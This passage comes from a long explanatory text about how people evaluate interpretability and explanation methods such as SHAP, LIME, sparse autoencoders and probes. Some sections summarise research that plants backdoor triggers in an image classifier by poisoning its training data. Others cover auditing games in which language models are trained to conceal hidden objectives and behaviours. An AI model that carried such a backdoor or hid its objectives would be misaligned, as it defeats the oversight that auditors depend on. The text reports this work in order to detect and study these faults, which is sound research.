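This result covers the worst case, and SHAP does answer these questions correctly for linear models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For one family of simple curves, the score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

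Running the model on altered inputs works better because it measures exactly what the person wants to know, whereas a SHAP score also depends on outputs for very different cases. Suppose we want to detect whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that runs the model on n random changes, never raises a false alarm, and has a sensitivity of

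1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a change of 5% in the feature and an effect of 1% on the output, five runs are enough to reach 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the test needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, which is easy with a small classifier but could take a lot of compute with a large one.

SHAP may still help with other tasks. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features such as asthma, and SHAP charts beat random ones in one version of the Airbnb experiment.

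Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" now means that it orders every pair of features. With the two blood-oxygen sensors, for example, retraining could shift a model's reliance from one sensor to the other without changing its accuracy. A complete and faithful ranking would then have to change, so it would not be stable. This matters more to a hospital that retrains its model monthly than to an auditor who examines one fixed model.

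### Finding faults and predicting outputs

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested fault-finding tools on an image classifier with 12 planted faults. The researchers planted them by retraining the classifier on data that included some pictures with a trigger and a wrong label. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a picture then made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Other triggers were objects, such as a fork, or textures that covered the whole picture, such as jellybeans.

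Casper and colleagues tested whether 16 attribution methods highlighted a sticker in pictures that already contained one. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using the classifier.

An auditor who didn't know about the sticker wouldn't have such pictures. Feature synthesis tools don't need them, because they construct their own images to push the classifier towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine such tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would get 12.5% right. None of the tools got people above 50%, and none helped much with textures. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which invited new entries for this benchmark, gives 49% as the rate to beat.

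The best tools came mainly from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for inputs that fool a model. Images made to activate particular neurons helped people less than images made to produce a particular answer from the classifier. So the tools that did best were the ones most like searching over inputs and watching the output. Real debugging is probably harder than this test, because models learn planted faults unusually strongly and participants chose from a list that contained the right answer.

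*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's outputs. The 1,150 online participants studied pictures alongside the classifier's answers, and some also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without heat maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Another identified leaves that lay people can't easily tell apart. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

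The table gives participants' average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heat maps, so 1 means no effect.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

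This is some of the best evidence for explanation methods. By the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM's maps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Maps made without the classifier didn't help, so highlighting alone doesn't explain the gain, whereas it explained most of the gain with the hotel reviews. Occlusion, which came second, is a simple method that covers part of the picture and runs the model again.

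None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. If it relies on the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which ear shape leads to which label. A more faithful map wouldn't necessarily fix this. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the methods that helped least were among those that scored best on a standard faithfulness measure.

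### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might supply the missing "what", because its features often seem to stand for recognisable concepts. It has two parts. The encoder turns a network's activations h into feature strengths

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from these features:

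ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Training determines the weights W and offsets b, using the sparsity penalty described earlier. Afterwards, a language model usually reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

The simpler alternative is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations to estimate, say, how likely a prompt is to be harmful. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) points out that, unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a probe needs labelled examples of the concept.

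In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. The linear probes did better and took little compute.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks. In one, a probe had to tell from a language model's activations whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied directly to the activations.

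An SAE can't add information to the activations, but it could make a pattern easier to learn when training data are scarce or bad. The researchers therefore also ran tests with tiny training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improves that person's results on test data. With plenty of training data, the person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without that option. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced. SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when labels were wrong, and usually when test data was altered.

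An SAE feature can fail when the data change. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Someone reading the label "mentions of living rooms" could not have told from it that the feature worked so much better in English.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why their own results differed. Anthropic's result came from a single dataset, and SAE probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues tested. Anthropic's probes also used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas theirs had used only the last token (a word or part of a word). When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6%. That fell to 8.7%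 when they added to the comparison an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. They had hoped SAEs would outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible. The result is about probing, and they don't present it as a verdict on SAEs in general.

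### Changing what a model does

Researchers can also use SAE features to change a model's behavior. For example, they can strengthen a feature for cakes while the model writes, and see whether it writes about cakes. *AxBench* (2025) tests this kind of steering by having another language model rate, from 0 to 2, how clearly the text contains the concept. SAEs did worse than simple baselines such as prompting, which in this example means asking the model to write about cakes.

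*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines on this benchmark, based on experiments with a Gemma model and topics from several Stack Exchange forums. This is a good reason not to treat the first result as final. But even if SAEs outperform baselines in some set-ups, it doesn't follow that a developer should normally choose them, especially when prompting takes a minute and needs no access to the model's activations.

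Kantamneni and colleagues found relatively few earlier cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. In one, removing SAE features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. But in another study, fixing the values of SAE features was worse than the alternatives at making a model forget what it knew about biological weapons.

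SAE features also seemed to improve a trained classifier in 2024, when Marks and colleagues used them to remove a bias. The classifier guessed people's jobs from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well. The SAE features did help, but the task was easier than it looked, so success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs. A developer who claims that interpretability improved a model's training should likewise compare it with the simplest change to the data that might have worked.

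### Finding what nobody was looking for

A researcher who deletes gendered words must already suspect that gender is the problem. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results come from tasks like this, where the researcher names the concept in advance and the tool only has to detect it or act on it. They accept that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at such tasks, but recommend SAEs for finding concepts nobody has thought of, such as a spurious pattern in a model that predicts patients' health.

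HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for collections of text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. An SAE turns each document into a list of feature strengths.
2. A statistical method such as the lasso selects the features that best predict an outcome, for example how many people clicked on a headline.
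3. A language model compares documents in which a selected feature is strong with documents in which it is absent, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to find differences between language models. One difference was that Grok-4's answers included requests for more context much more often than GPT-5's did. A researcher could easily have tested for this with a simple classifier, but only after thinking to look for it.

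The distinction between discovery and detection explains why a linear probe is the wrong baseline for some uses of an SAE, but discovery has simple baselines too. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. It could do this because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers then applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it, too, responded most to punctuation.

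A defender of SAEs can fairly reply that the researchers ran the baseline second, when they already knew what they would find. The SAE also had practical advantages. Labels for its features were already available online, and the SAE splits a pattern into several parts, while a probe gives only one overall direction. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give one group an SAE and another group a probe or a language model that reads the texts, then count the real patterns each group finds.

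Researchers would have to check each pattern on new data, because the features' automatic labels can be wrong. One feature picked out texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The lasso's choice among correlated features can also be arbitrary. These problems matter less for discovery than for explanation, since a wrong hypothesis will usually fail the check and only waste some time.

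Another of their datasets marks sentences as grammatical or not, and 25% of its labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. Both methods had led the researchers to suspect that the labels were wrong.

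### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An audit tests discovery directly. Researchers train a model to have a behaviour that it conceals, then see whether an auditor who doesn't know about the behaviour can find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. SAEs were one of the tools, but semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline.

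*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, and uses AI agents as auditors. The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs (black-box tools) and had a built-in procedure for questioning it. Tools that look inside the model gave a benefit beyond ordinary prompting on some targets. Their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use, so the researchers had to develop several stages of filtering. Even when a tool found relevant evidence, the agents didn't always use it successfully.

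A tool can therefore look better if researchers score only the evidence it produces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores two tools this way. An activation oracle describes a model's activations in words, and a language model judges how relevant the description is to the hidden behaviour. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into tokens, and its score depends on how much probability falls on relevant ones. Each tool is tried on two or three layers, and only its best score counts. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour couldn't tell which layer scored best, so the scores may overstate how much the tools would help in practice.

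*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with a tool than without it, which is closer to the performance criterion. It also warns that results from planted behaviours can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally. *AuditBench* recommends testing tools on many types of model, because a tool that works on one type may fail on harder ones.

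The measured gain from an interpretability tool can be small. In an audit by Guo and colleagues, an auditor decided whether a model's training data included toxic comments, with the help of between one and five of the most important SAE features. One or two features added nothing to accuracy, three added 0.02, four added 0.03, and five added 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05).

An ideal auditor could have gotten nearly all the useful information from three features. The real auditor kept improving with a fourth and fifth, but still performed well below what was possible. Perhaps the extra features made the same evidence easier to notice.

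Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor in place of a person. Human auditors might use the features better or worse. They also measured the gain against Qwen without any features, so it doesn't show that the SAE would beat a simpler aid, such as more samples of the audited model's writing.

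## Can the test be applied to a single case?

The auditor that Guo and colleagues studied was right 4 percentage points more often with five SAE features than with none. That is an average over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the features helped with any particular one. But people often care about a single case, such as their own loan application or the patient in front of them, and may want to know whether an explanation improved that decision.

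Two obstacles make it hard to tell whether an explanation improved a particular decision. The outcome may depend partly on chance, so a better decision can lead to a worse outcome. Even when chance plays no part, we see only the decision that someone made with the explanation, not the one they would have made without it.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In a December 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman wrote that researchers often define "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. She thought this definition was incoherent, and gave an example when a reader asked why. Suppose someone accepts an AI's suggestion because they correctly judge that it is more likely to be right than they are. If the suggestion turns out to be wrong, most researchers who study reliance would call this over-reliance, even though accepting it was the best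 choice at the time.

Another participant compared this to betting at even odds that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. The bet wins two times in three, so a gambler who loses money when the die lands on 5 didn't make a mistake. Someone in the same discussion quoted a poker players' rule for this: "don't evaluate the play, evaluate the strategy".

Good decisions should lead to good outcomes on average, which one reader raised as a possible objection to the rule. This is why performance is defined as an average. A single outcome reflects both the quality of the decision and luck, but luck tends to even out over many cases.

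Fok and Weld made the same point with two identical loan applications. They use the terms "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance for the two ways of judging a person's trust in an AI. If someone who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and the AI is wrong in that case, the reliance is inappropriate only under the outcome-graded definition.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance as the share of disagreements between a person and an AI in which the person goes with the AI. People over-rely if this rate is higher than it would be for an ideal agent choosing between the same two recommendations, so a single decision can't count as over-reliance.

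The definition changes the interpretation of one experiment. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help with law school admission questions because people over-relied on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. A way to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones would therefore have helped more than a warning to trust it less.

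### A better forecast can get a worse score

Suppose a lender thinks a borrower has a 0.6 probability of repaying a loan. After seeing an explanation, the lender raises this to 0.8, which is the true probability. We can measure the improvement with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the lender gave to what happened. With base 2 logarithms, the score is in bits. Scores closer to zero are better.

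| Outcome | Score for 0.6 (or 0.4 for default) | Score for 0.8 (or 0.2 for default) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | −0.737 | −0.322 | +0.415 |
| Borrower defaults | −1.322 | −2.322 | −1.000 |

The expected change is

0.8 × 0.415 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.132 bits.

The explanation gave the lender exactly the right probability, but one borrower in five will default, and each of those cases counts against it.

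A bad explanation can also look good in most cases. If the true probability had been 0.6, the same change from 0.6 to 0.8 would have made the forecast worse by an expected 0.151 bits. Yet the explanation would have seemed to help in the 60% of cases where the borrower repaid, so counting how often it helped would give the wrong answer. The change improves the expected score only if the true probability is above about 0.71.

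The luck evens out only over a fair number of cases. If the true probability is 0.8 and the lender makes the same change for ten similar borrowers, the total score has about a one-in-three chance of falling. With a hundred borrowers, the chance is about one in a hundred.

We can follow the poker rule and still learn from outcomes. A default was half as probable under the new forecast as under the old one, so it is weak evidence against the new forecast. If the explanation had moved the lender from 0.6 to 0.999, a default would have been 400 times less probable under the new forecast than under the old one. One such case would be a good reason to doubt the explanation.

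### The missing comparison

The second obstacle remains even when chance plays no part in the outcome. Suppose someone uses a SHAP chart to estimate the price of a house that has already sold, and is wrong by $10,000. We know the true price, but to tell whether the chart helped, we also need to know what the same person would have guessed without it. We can't find out by asking for a new guess without the chart, because the person will remember what it showed.

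Researchers can ask people for their own guess before showing them the AI's prediction. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions, with their earlier guess still on the screen. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw a SHAP chart, and a third saw the chart with some features highlighted. The highlighted features gave the AI information that people's own guesses tended to lack.

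The researchers could calculate how much each person improved on each house, but that improvement included the effects of the prediction, the explanation and a second look. They had to compare the groups to isolate the explanation's effect. With the AI that had more potential to improve people's own judgements, the average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 with the SHAP chart and 6.94 with the highlighted chart.

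Highlighting therefore reduced the average error by about one percentage point more than the other conditions did. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, they can attribute this difference to what each group saw. But the result doesn't show who benefited. Everyone may have improved by an extra point, or half may have improved by an extra five points while the other half did worse by three.

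Sometimes we know enough about what would have happened without the explanation that we don't need an experiment to be confident it helped. If someone solves an enormous maze in ten seconds with a highlighted path, the path almost certainly helped. Readable rules almost certainly also helped the pneumonia researchers find the asthma fault, but we can't infer from one such case how often rules help people find faults.

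### Running the same decision again

A language model can repeat a decision from scratch, because earlier runs don't affect it unless someone puts them in its prompt. Guo and colleagues' auditor was a language model, so researchers could give it the same text a hundred times with the SAE features and a hundred times without them. If it named the right source in 80 runs with the features and 55 without, the features would have raised its chance of identifying that text's source by roughly 25 percentage points.

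This measures performance on a single case, but only for that auditor. A human auditor might find the same features useless. The measurement also works well partly because the answer is fixed, since one of two models wrote the text. If the task were to predict whether a borrower will repay, researchers would have to compare all 200 answers with the same repayment or default. More runs would give a better estimate of how the explanation changes the model's forecasts, but they wouldn't reduce the role of luck in that one outcome.

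To remove that luck, researchers can use tasks where they know the true probability, such as card games or simulated loans, and score the forecast against that probability instead of the outcome. In the lender's case, they would credit the explanation with 0.132 bits whether or not the borrower repaid. They would still need to know what the lender would have forecast without the explanation.

With real loans or patients, researchers have to estimate the probability of an outcome from similar cases. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* does this to define an "instance-level" value of information. One of its examples is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one scores −100, carrying one on a dry day scores −50, and anything else scores 0.

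Suppose it rains on 30% of all days and 60% of cloudy days. Someone who knows only the first figure should leave the umbrella at home, for an expected score of −30. On a cloudy day, leaving it would score −60 on average and taking it −20, so knowing that the day is cloudy is worth 40 points. On any particular cloudy day, though, a person who takes the umbrella gains 100 points over leaving it if it rains and loses 50 if it doesn't. Even this "instance-level" value of 40 points is therefore an average over all the days that look the same.

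### Pointwise usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, describe a way to score single cases by comparing two trained models. They start from the idea that information is useful to a model only if the model can extract it. An encrypted film review contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original does, but an ordinary language model can't extract it.

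To measure usable information, they train one model on the inputs and another of the same kind on empty inputs, so that the second learns only how common each label is. For a case with input x and correct label y, the pointwise V-information is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g[∅](y) is the probability that the model without the input gives to the correct label, and g′[x](y) is the probability from the model with the input. V stands for the family of models that the researchers chose. The average PVI over a whole dataset estimates how much information about the labels that family can extract from the inputs.

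The same idea applies to explanations if the first model gets the case alone and the second gets the case with its explanation. An explanation that adds nothing for an ideal agent can still add usable information for a limited model, just as decrypting a text can.

The formula gives the same numbers as the lender's forecasts. If the model without the explanation puts the probability of repayment at 0.6 and the model with it at 0.8, the score is 0.415 bits for a borrower who repays and −1 bit for one who defaults. So PVI supplies the missing comparison, at least for models, but the score still depends partly on chance. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a single PVI can be negative even though the true average can't be.

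A negative value can also mean that the label is wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed" was labelled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.51 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the sentence may be grammatical, because "chew" doesn't always need an object. A very low score is a reason to examine the case before blaming the input or the explanation.

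The two models also come from separate training runs, which adds some noise. On a large dataset of sentence pairs, PVI values from different runs of the same model correlated above 0.85. Values from different kinds of model correlated above 0.80 on that dataset, but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar dataset, where the models could extract less information. If an explanation adds only a little information, its scores for single cases will probably be unreliable too.

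In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) adapted this approach to explanations written in ordinary language. Their baseline is a sentence that merely combines the question with the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation scores well only if it makes the answer more probable than this sentence does, so it should get no credit for repeating the answer.

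However, the score can be calculated for whatever answer the model gave, so an explanation that gives new reasons for a wrong answer can get a positive score. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend using the score alongside accuracy. The score measures how well an explanation supports an answer, which is different from whether the explanation leads to better answers.

*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) mentions two projects that used PVI to evaluate written reasoning and found that it captured the flow of information expected in good reasoning. None of these scores measures whether an explanation helped a person, because models make both predictions.

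### Averages for smaller groups

Researchers can better estimate an explanation's effect in a single case by averaging over similar cases. Suppose SHAP charts raise the share of correct decisions in a hospital from 70% to 75%. The invented figures below show how this average could hide a group of patients for whom the charts make decisions worse.

| Patients | Share of patients | Correct without charts | Correct with charts |
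|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| With asthma | 10% | 70% | 57% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 75% |

A doctor with an asthmatic patient should care more about the fall of 13 points than about the overall gain of 5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate group averages of PVI in a similar way. In their dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words shared by the two sentences gave the model an average of 0.415 bits for implication, 0.298 for contradiction and 0.177 for neither. The researchers trained the models on all the pairs before dividing the pairs into groups. If they had trained on only one group, every pair would have had the same label, and no input could have added information.

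These groups are useful for studying a dataset, but nobody could use them to decide when to show an explanation, because they depend on the correct answer. The same is true of "cases where the AI is wrong". A commenter on Hullman's post complained that people in AI often use measures that condition on the outcome, such as false positive rates, even when the outcome depends on chance. A group can guide a decision only if it depends on something people know beforehand, such as whether the patient has asthma.

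Smaller groups also give noisier averages. If a hospital checks 20 groups for which the charts make no difference, using the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about one false positive. It can reduce this problem by naming a few groups before the trial and testing any surprising result on new patients.

A patient also has no single right group. An 80-year-old with asthma belongs with other asthmatic patients and with other 80-year-olds, and the charts might help one group and harm the other. If the hospital looks only at 80-year-olds with asthma, it may have too few patients to tell whether the charts help. One of Hullman's readers raised the same difficulty about elections: to judge a forecast for the 2016 US presidential election by a model's record, we have to decide which other elections are comparable.

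### Rules for when to show an explanation

A hospital can decide when to show charts by adopting a rule and testing its average results, without knowing whether a chart helped a particular patient. With the figures above, doctors would make 76.3% of decisions correctly if they saw charts only for patients without asthma, compared with 75% if they always saw charts. Following the rule would still be the right choice for an individual patient even if the doctor made a mistake.

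In the house-price experiment, the researchers applied a rule of this kind by highlighting a feature only if the information that the AI got from it could add at least 25 cents to a participant's bonus. Randomly chosen highlights helped with the hotel reviews, but the house-price experiment had no group that saw random highlights, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the rule.

Such rules don't always work, as Bansal and colleagues found when they varied the explanation with the AI's confidence.

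### Checking what the explanation claims

A local explanation makes a claim about one output, and we can often check that claim without knowing the outcome. If a chart attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's income, the lender can change the income and rerun the model as often as necessary. The model's output doesn't depend on whether the borrower later repays.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, used this kind of check to find mistakes in individual explanations. They studied neural networks that predict ratings from beer reviews. The first part of each network selects some of the words, and the second part predicts the rating from those words alone.

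The network's choice of words could itself carry information about the rest of the review, so the researchers kept only reviews for which the network selected all the same words again when given those words alone. In these reviews, the unselected words had no effect on the prediction. Each review also had to contain at least one selected word whose removal changed the prediction by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation that ranked a word with no effect above such a word was definitely wrong about that review.

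For aroma predictions, LIME ranked a word with no effect first in 14.8% of the reviews, and SHAP did so in 4.2%. LIME made at least one definite ranking mistake in 32.1% of the reviews, and SHAP in 13.5%. Only about 12% of the original aroma reviews met both requirements, so the rates may differ for the rest. But each mistake is about a particular review and can be established without an average.

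To check an explanation this way, we have to be clear about what it means. Camburu and colleagues describe a simple program that scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". One review calls the film nice and, in fact, very good, so it scores 0.9. Deleting "nice" doesn't change the score, while deleting "very" lowers it to 0.7. Yet SHAP gives "nice" an attribution of 0.367 and "very" only 0.116.

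Although these numbers explain a single review, SHAP gets them by averaging over versions of the review with different words missing, and "nice" matters in many of those versions. The numbers are correct as averages, but many users would read them as showing which words the program needed to give this review 0.9, and that reading is wrong.

Deleting one word at a time can also mislead. If either of two words in a review is enough for a high score, deleting just one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Deleting both would reveal their effect.

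People who want explanations to improve performance can correctly reply that none of this shows that an explanation is useful. A single case can show that an explanation is false, but rarely that it helped. For example, a lender might read a perfectly faithful chart and make the same decision as before.

The check is still valuable because it helps distinguish bad luck from a false explanation. Suppose a borrower defaults after an explanation persuaded the lender to approve the loan. If the explanation described the model correctly, the default may be one of the one-in-five cases the lender should have expected. If the explanation named a feature that had no effect on the output, it misled the lender, and would have done so even if the borrower had repaid. A method could regularly produce false explanations like this and still improve decisions on average. An applicant who receives one has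 a legitimate complaint, however much the method helps everyone else.

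## Can case-by-case explanations raise accuracy by revealing the answer?

In the beer-review networks that Camburu and colleagues studied, which words the network selected could carry information about the rest of the review. The same problem can affect any method that selects different features in each case. If the selection depends on the answer, someone who has learned the pattern can infer the answer from it, so the explanations can improve predictions without explaining them, even if the selected features are useless as evidence.

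### One set of features, or one for each case

The ordinary lasso selects one set of features for a whole dataset, which works badly when different features matter in different cases. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. A single list would have to include the temperature and all four drinks. Instance-wise feature selection chooses a separate list for each day, so it can leave out hot chocolate on warmer days.

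Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method of this kind, called L2X. It trains two neural networks together. The selector gets all the features of a case and chooses k of them. The predictor gets only the chosen features, with zeros in place of the others, and predicts the label. The label can be the true outcome or the output of a model that someone wants to explain. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

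E[log q(y | x_S)], where S contains k features,

x_S is the features in S with their values, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y. Chen and colleagues derive this from mutual information, a measure of how much the chosen features reduce uncertainty about the label. Once L2X is trained, it explains a new case in a single pass, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the model.

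INVASE, by Yoon and colleagues, lets the number of features vary from case to case. It maximises

E[log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|],

where |S| is the number of features shown and λ is a penalty for each one.

### How the choice can give away the answer

Suppose a dataset has three features, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label always equals feature 3. A good selector would always show feature 3. But the selector has access to all three features, so it could instead show feature 1 whenever the label is 1 and feature 2 whenever the label is 0. A predictor trained with this selector can learn to infer the label from which feature is shown. It will be right every time, although the values of features 1 and 2 are unrelated to the label.

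L2X's objective scores these two selectors equally, because both allow perfect predictions from one feature. INVASE's objective can even favour a bad selector. If the predictor can distinguish a hidden feature from a zero, the selector could show feature 1 when the label is 1 and nothing when the label is 0. Predictions would still be perfect, but the average penalty would be λ/2 instead of λ.

Researchers call this encoding or label leakage. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that the problem extends beyond this example. If the features fully determine the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the best solution under a penalty like INVASE's shows at most one feature per case.

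They also found encoding in practice. They trained L2X to show its predictor a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector had to classify the image itself and pass the class to the predictor through the pixel's position.

The 96.0% accuracy is a real result, because the selector computed each answer from the image without access to the test labels. But the pixel is not the evidence for the answer.

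### Training the predictor on random choices

A code is useless to a predictor that hasn't learned it. REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, therefore trains the predictor on features chosen by coin flips. The predictor maximises

E[log q(y | x_R)],

where R is a random set of features that doesn't depend on the case. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each feature as in INVASE.

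In the three-feature example, a random choice of features carries no information about the label. When feature 3 is hidden, the best the predictor can do is give each label a probability of 50%. The selector that switches between features 1 and 2 now gets only 50% accuracy, while one that shows feature 3 gets 100%. The selector will therefore learn to show feature 3 unless the penalty is too high.

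A predictor trained this way can also test other methods' choices, which Jethani and colleagues call EVAL-X. The table gives their results for the digits. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
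| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X looks best in the first column, but in the second it does about as well as guessing.

The researchers got similar results with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

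EVAL-X favours REAL-X to some extent, because REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor. The radiologists' rankings don't have this bias, and they agree with EVAL-X. A low EVAL-X score could also reflect EVAL-X's difficulty with an unusual selection rather than a problem with the selection, because EVAL-X has to learn to predict from any combination of features, and an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. But Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained on each combination of features.

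### Leaving out the feature that decides what matters

Some selections are misleading even though every feature they show is relevant. In the café example, a selector could leave out the temperature because the predictor can already infer that the day is cold from the presence of hot chocolate on the list. Someone reading the lists would see different drinks on different days but not learn why.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan helps predict whether they will die. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin acts as a switch that determines which other input is useful. On three artificial datasets with such a switch, REAL-X always selected it, while INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%.

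On one of these datasets, INVASE's own predictor was more accurate than REAL-X's, at 71.3% compared with 70.1%. But with EVAL-X, INVASE scored lower, at 66.8% compared with 68.6% for REAL-X. However, about 11% of the features REAL-X selected on this dataset were irrelevant, compared with 1% for INVASE.

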